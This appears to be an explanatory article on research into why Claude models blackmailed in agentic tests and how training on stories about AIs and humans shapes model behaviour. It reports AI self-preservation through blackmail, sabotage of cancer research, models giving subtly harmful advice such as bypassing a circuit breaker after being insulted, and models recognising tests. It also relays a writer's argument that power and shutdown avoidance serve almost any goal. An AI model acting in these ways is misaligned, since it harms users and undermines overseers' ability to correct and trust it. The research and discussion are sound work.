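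The researchers now think a gap in Claude 4's training was mostly responsible for the blackmail. Nearly all of its harmlessness training had consisted of chats with a user, without tools. This had been enough while people mostly used Claude for conversation. The blackmail test gave it tools, and the researchers think it then fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

In a related test, an AI working on cancer research has an opportunity to sabotage the work. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name than when it called the AI Claude. The safety training seems to have tied good behaviour partly to the Claude character, so less of it carried over when the model played someone else. But the model still misbehaved quite often under its own name, so the name can't be the whole explanation.

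The researchers also tried to change what the model expected of AIs in general. They trained it on invented documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out its intended character and values, and on stories about AIs that live up to it. In one experiment this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Many described ordinary difficult conversations. Some narrated an AI's thoughts as it set boundaries or handled self-criticism, because the researchers wanted to show good reasons and a stable temperament as well as good actions. They aren't sure whether that psychological detail matters, or whether any stories about kind AIs would have the same effect.

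Another method involved no stories about AIs. The researchers first trained Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing temptations very similar to those in the tests. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons brought the rate down to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens brought it to about 1%. The researchers then got the same improvement from just 3 million tokens of conversations in which a human faces a moral dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. Unlike the tests, these conversations did not put the AI in danger or give it an opportunity for blackmail.

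These results suggest that Claude's safety training had a gap and that several kinds of text can help fill it. They don't show what the model relied on where that training was missing. Kutasov and colleagues write that it "most likely" learned its expectations of AIs from science fiction, but they did not retest Claude without science fiction in its pretraining data. Training on their stories about good AIs reduced blackmail, but this doesn't show that stories about bad AIs had caused it, because the cause could have been a lack of good examples.

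The model could have learned about blackmail elsewhere. Its training text includes crime novels, court reports and accounts of office politics, in which people who learn a damaging secret often use it. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues tried to trace which training documents most influenced a model's statement that it did not want to be shut down. One of the most influential was about a person struggling to survive in a desert.

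In its announcement on X, Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", a category that includes forum arguments, newspaper columns and safety research as well as science fiction. Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, quotes that wording but also says the company had traced the problem to fictional stories. The headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) omits the company's "we believe", but the article describes the explanation as plausible but probably incomplete.

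Both articles also report that newer Claude models no longer blackmail anyone in the test. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are weaker evidence that Anthropic's broader methods work, because Anthropic had trained both models on similar scenarios. In situations very different from those scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5. The result for Opus 4.5 is better evidence because it also blackmailed no one, even though it was not trained on such scenarios.

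### Human characters count too

*Story Imprinting* (September 2026) casts doubt on an assumption behind most of this debate, that a model learns how an AI behaves mainly from characters who are AIs. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (continued its training on a small, specialised set of text) on 6,000 short stories about people, in which a knowledgeable character gives someone advice. In 100 of the stories, the person asking for help turns rude, and the adviser responds with friendly advice that would do subtle harm.

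The model then did the same to its users. When a user insulted it in an ordinary conversation, it gave harmful advice 16% of the time, compared with 0.9% for a model trained only on the harmless stories. The model trained on the 100 bad stories never did so when users stayed polite. In one conversation about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, a model trained on such stories gave sensible safety advice at first, but recommended bypassing the breaker after the user insulted it.

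Models also picked up attitudes that no character had expressed aloud. In another set of stories, people gave good advice about spreadsheets while their body language suggested that they hated the work. After training on these stories, the model Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over comforting somebody 16% of the time, compared with 66% after training on stories in which the adviser seemed to enjoy spreadsheets.

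To find out which characters had the most influence, the researchers gave helpful and dismissive characters different harmless quirks. When told not to do something, helpful characters started talking about bees and dismissive ones about crows. The researchers also swapped the quirks, in case bees were easier to learn. The trained model copied the helpful characters' quirk in about half of its conversations and the dismissive characters' quirk in about a tenth. When the model played a dismissive character, it copied the dismissive characters' quirk more often than the helpful characters'. A model seems to learn most from characters who resemble the one it is playing.

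In preliminary tests, stories about AIs had no significantly greater influence than stories about humans. If that result holds up, a courteous doctor who quietly poisons rude patients could be a worse influence on a chatbot than the Terminator, because the Terminator has very little in common with a chatbot. HAL would be a more plausible influence than either, because he is polite, knowledgeable and there to help.

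This finding complicates the idea that a model uses stories as evidence about what kind of AI it is. On one popular account, which the paper calls the Persona Selection Model, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant. But the model also copied a man who talks about bees, even though a story about him is no evidence about an AI's personality. The researchers suggest that the model learned to link a kind of situation with a response, and then gave that response in any situation that was similar enough.

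These were artificial stories with little plot, and the models saw thousands of similar ones in a row. In real training, stories are a small part of a huge mixture. When the researchers mixed some of their stories with ordinary pretraining text, the stories influenced the models much less. The experiments show that human characters can influence an assistant, but they don't show how much real novels do.

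### What Anthropic tells Claude about fictional AIs

Anthropic has also tried to address the problem by telling its model, Claude, that the old stories are about something else. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes Claude as a new kind of entity, distinct from every idea of AI in its training data, including "the robotic AI of science fiction". Anthropic doesn't want Claude to think that past and present fears about AI necessarily apply to it, and says Claude may have a chance to prove them wrong.

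Anthropic trains Claude on this text, so the passage is partly meant to make Claude fit its description. If a model can pick up a character from descriptions of AI, it makes sense to give it a description of a trustworthy one. But Anthropic can't simply tell Claude that it is safe. In the same document, Anthropic warns that Claude may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it, and gives this as a reason to let people correct it. A model that believed the encouraging passage too strongly might see less need for correction. The word "necessarily" leaves room for both the encouragement and the warning.

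There is also some evidence that a model can learn about the character without adopting it. Kutasov and colleagues found that their models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

### Should authors write kinder robots?

If good examples work so well, producing more of them may help. Kokotajlo's team, quoted by Transformer, suggested that a developer could "give an AI one million stories of AIs behaving well". One organisation has received a $5,000 grant to explore an AI fiction publishing house for this purpose.

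An individual novelist would have very little effect this way. A novel of 100,000 words is about 133,000 tokens, or roughly one part in four million of the text that Tice and colleagues used. Commercial models train on far more. The good examples in their most successful experiment came to about 5.5 billion tokens, as much as 40,000 novels. A famous story has more influence than its length suggests, because people retell it in reviews, jokes and arguments, but no novelist can count on writing one as famous as *2001*. A developer that wants thousands of stories about good AIs can have a model write them, as Anthropic did.

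Developers can also act without involving authors. They can remove stories about evil AI from the training text, though Transformer reports that this works only if they catch roughly 90% of the problematic examples. They can instead label such stories as bad, so that a model learns to recognise the type and treat unlabelled examples the same way. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that adding good examples is more effective than removing bad ones.

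The best case for removing text from training data concerns security research rather than fiction. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, argues that developers should leave out discussions of security measures, so that a misaligned model would have to work out for itself how to get round them and might make a mistake that people could catch. Models that learn to recognise tests are also a more practical problem than models that learn the plot of *The Terminator*. Redwood found that on some tests, Claude Sonnet 4 recognised that it was being tested less than 10% of the time, while Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time. Redwood thought the newer model had probably seen such tests during training.

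A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article rejected the whole approach. In the writer's view, fictional AIs often behave badly for the same reason real ones would, which is that gaining power and avoiding shutdown help with almost any goal. The writer argued that kinder stories would not change that, and added that nobody can understand how to be good without understanding how to be bad.

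The point about understanding is persuasive, and the experiments support it. Many of the documents that made Tice's models behave better describe an AI that considers a harmful act and decides against it. Models trained on text with almost nothing about AI behaved worse than the models trained on these documents, perhaps because their training text included no examples of such a decision.

The argument about goals is harder to assess. Blackmail would have been as useful to Claude Opus 4.5 as to Opus 4, but the newer model didn't use it in the tests, so training can change how a model responds to the same incentive. The writer could fairly reply that neither model is intelligent enough to settle the matter. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

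Scholars who want new stories about AI usually have human readers in mind. In Scientific American, Nina Beguš of the University of California, Berkeley, asks for fiction that considers "machines for what they are", and Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab wonders why science fiction so seldom offers hope. The Future of Life Institute has helped run a contest for television scripts about fair uses of AI. The winner of the first contest imagined a town where AI serves everybody equally. Although the contest sought hopeful stories, the script includes a murder that disturbs the town's peace, presumably because a plot needs something to go wrong.

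That doesn't necessarily make the story worse as training data. The useful examples in these experiments include danger and temptation, and what matters is how the AI responds. A version of *2001* written as training data could keep HAL's contradictory orders and the threat to disconnect him, but have him tell Bowman about the orders and accept being disconnected. It would probably be a duller film, but developers could still train models on it.
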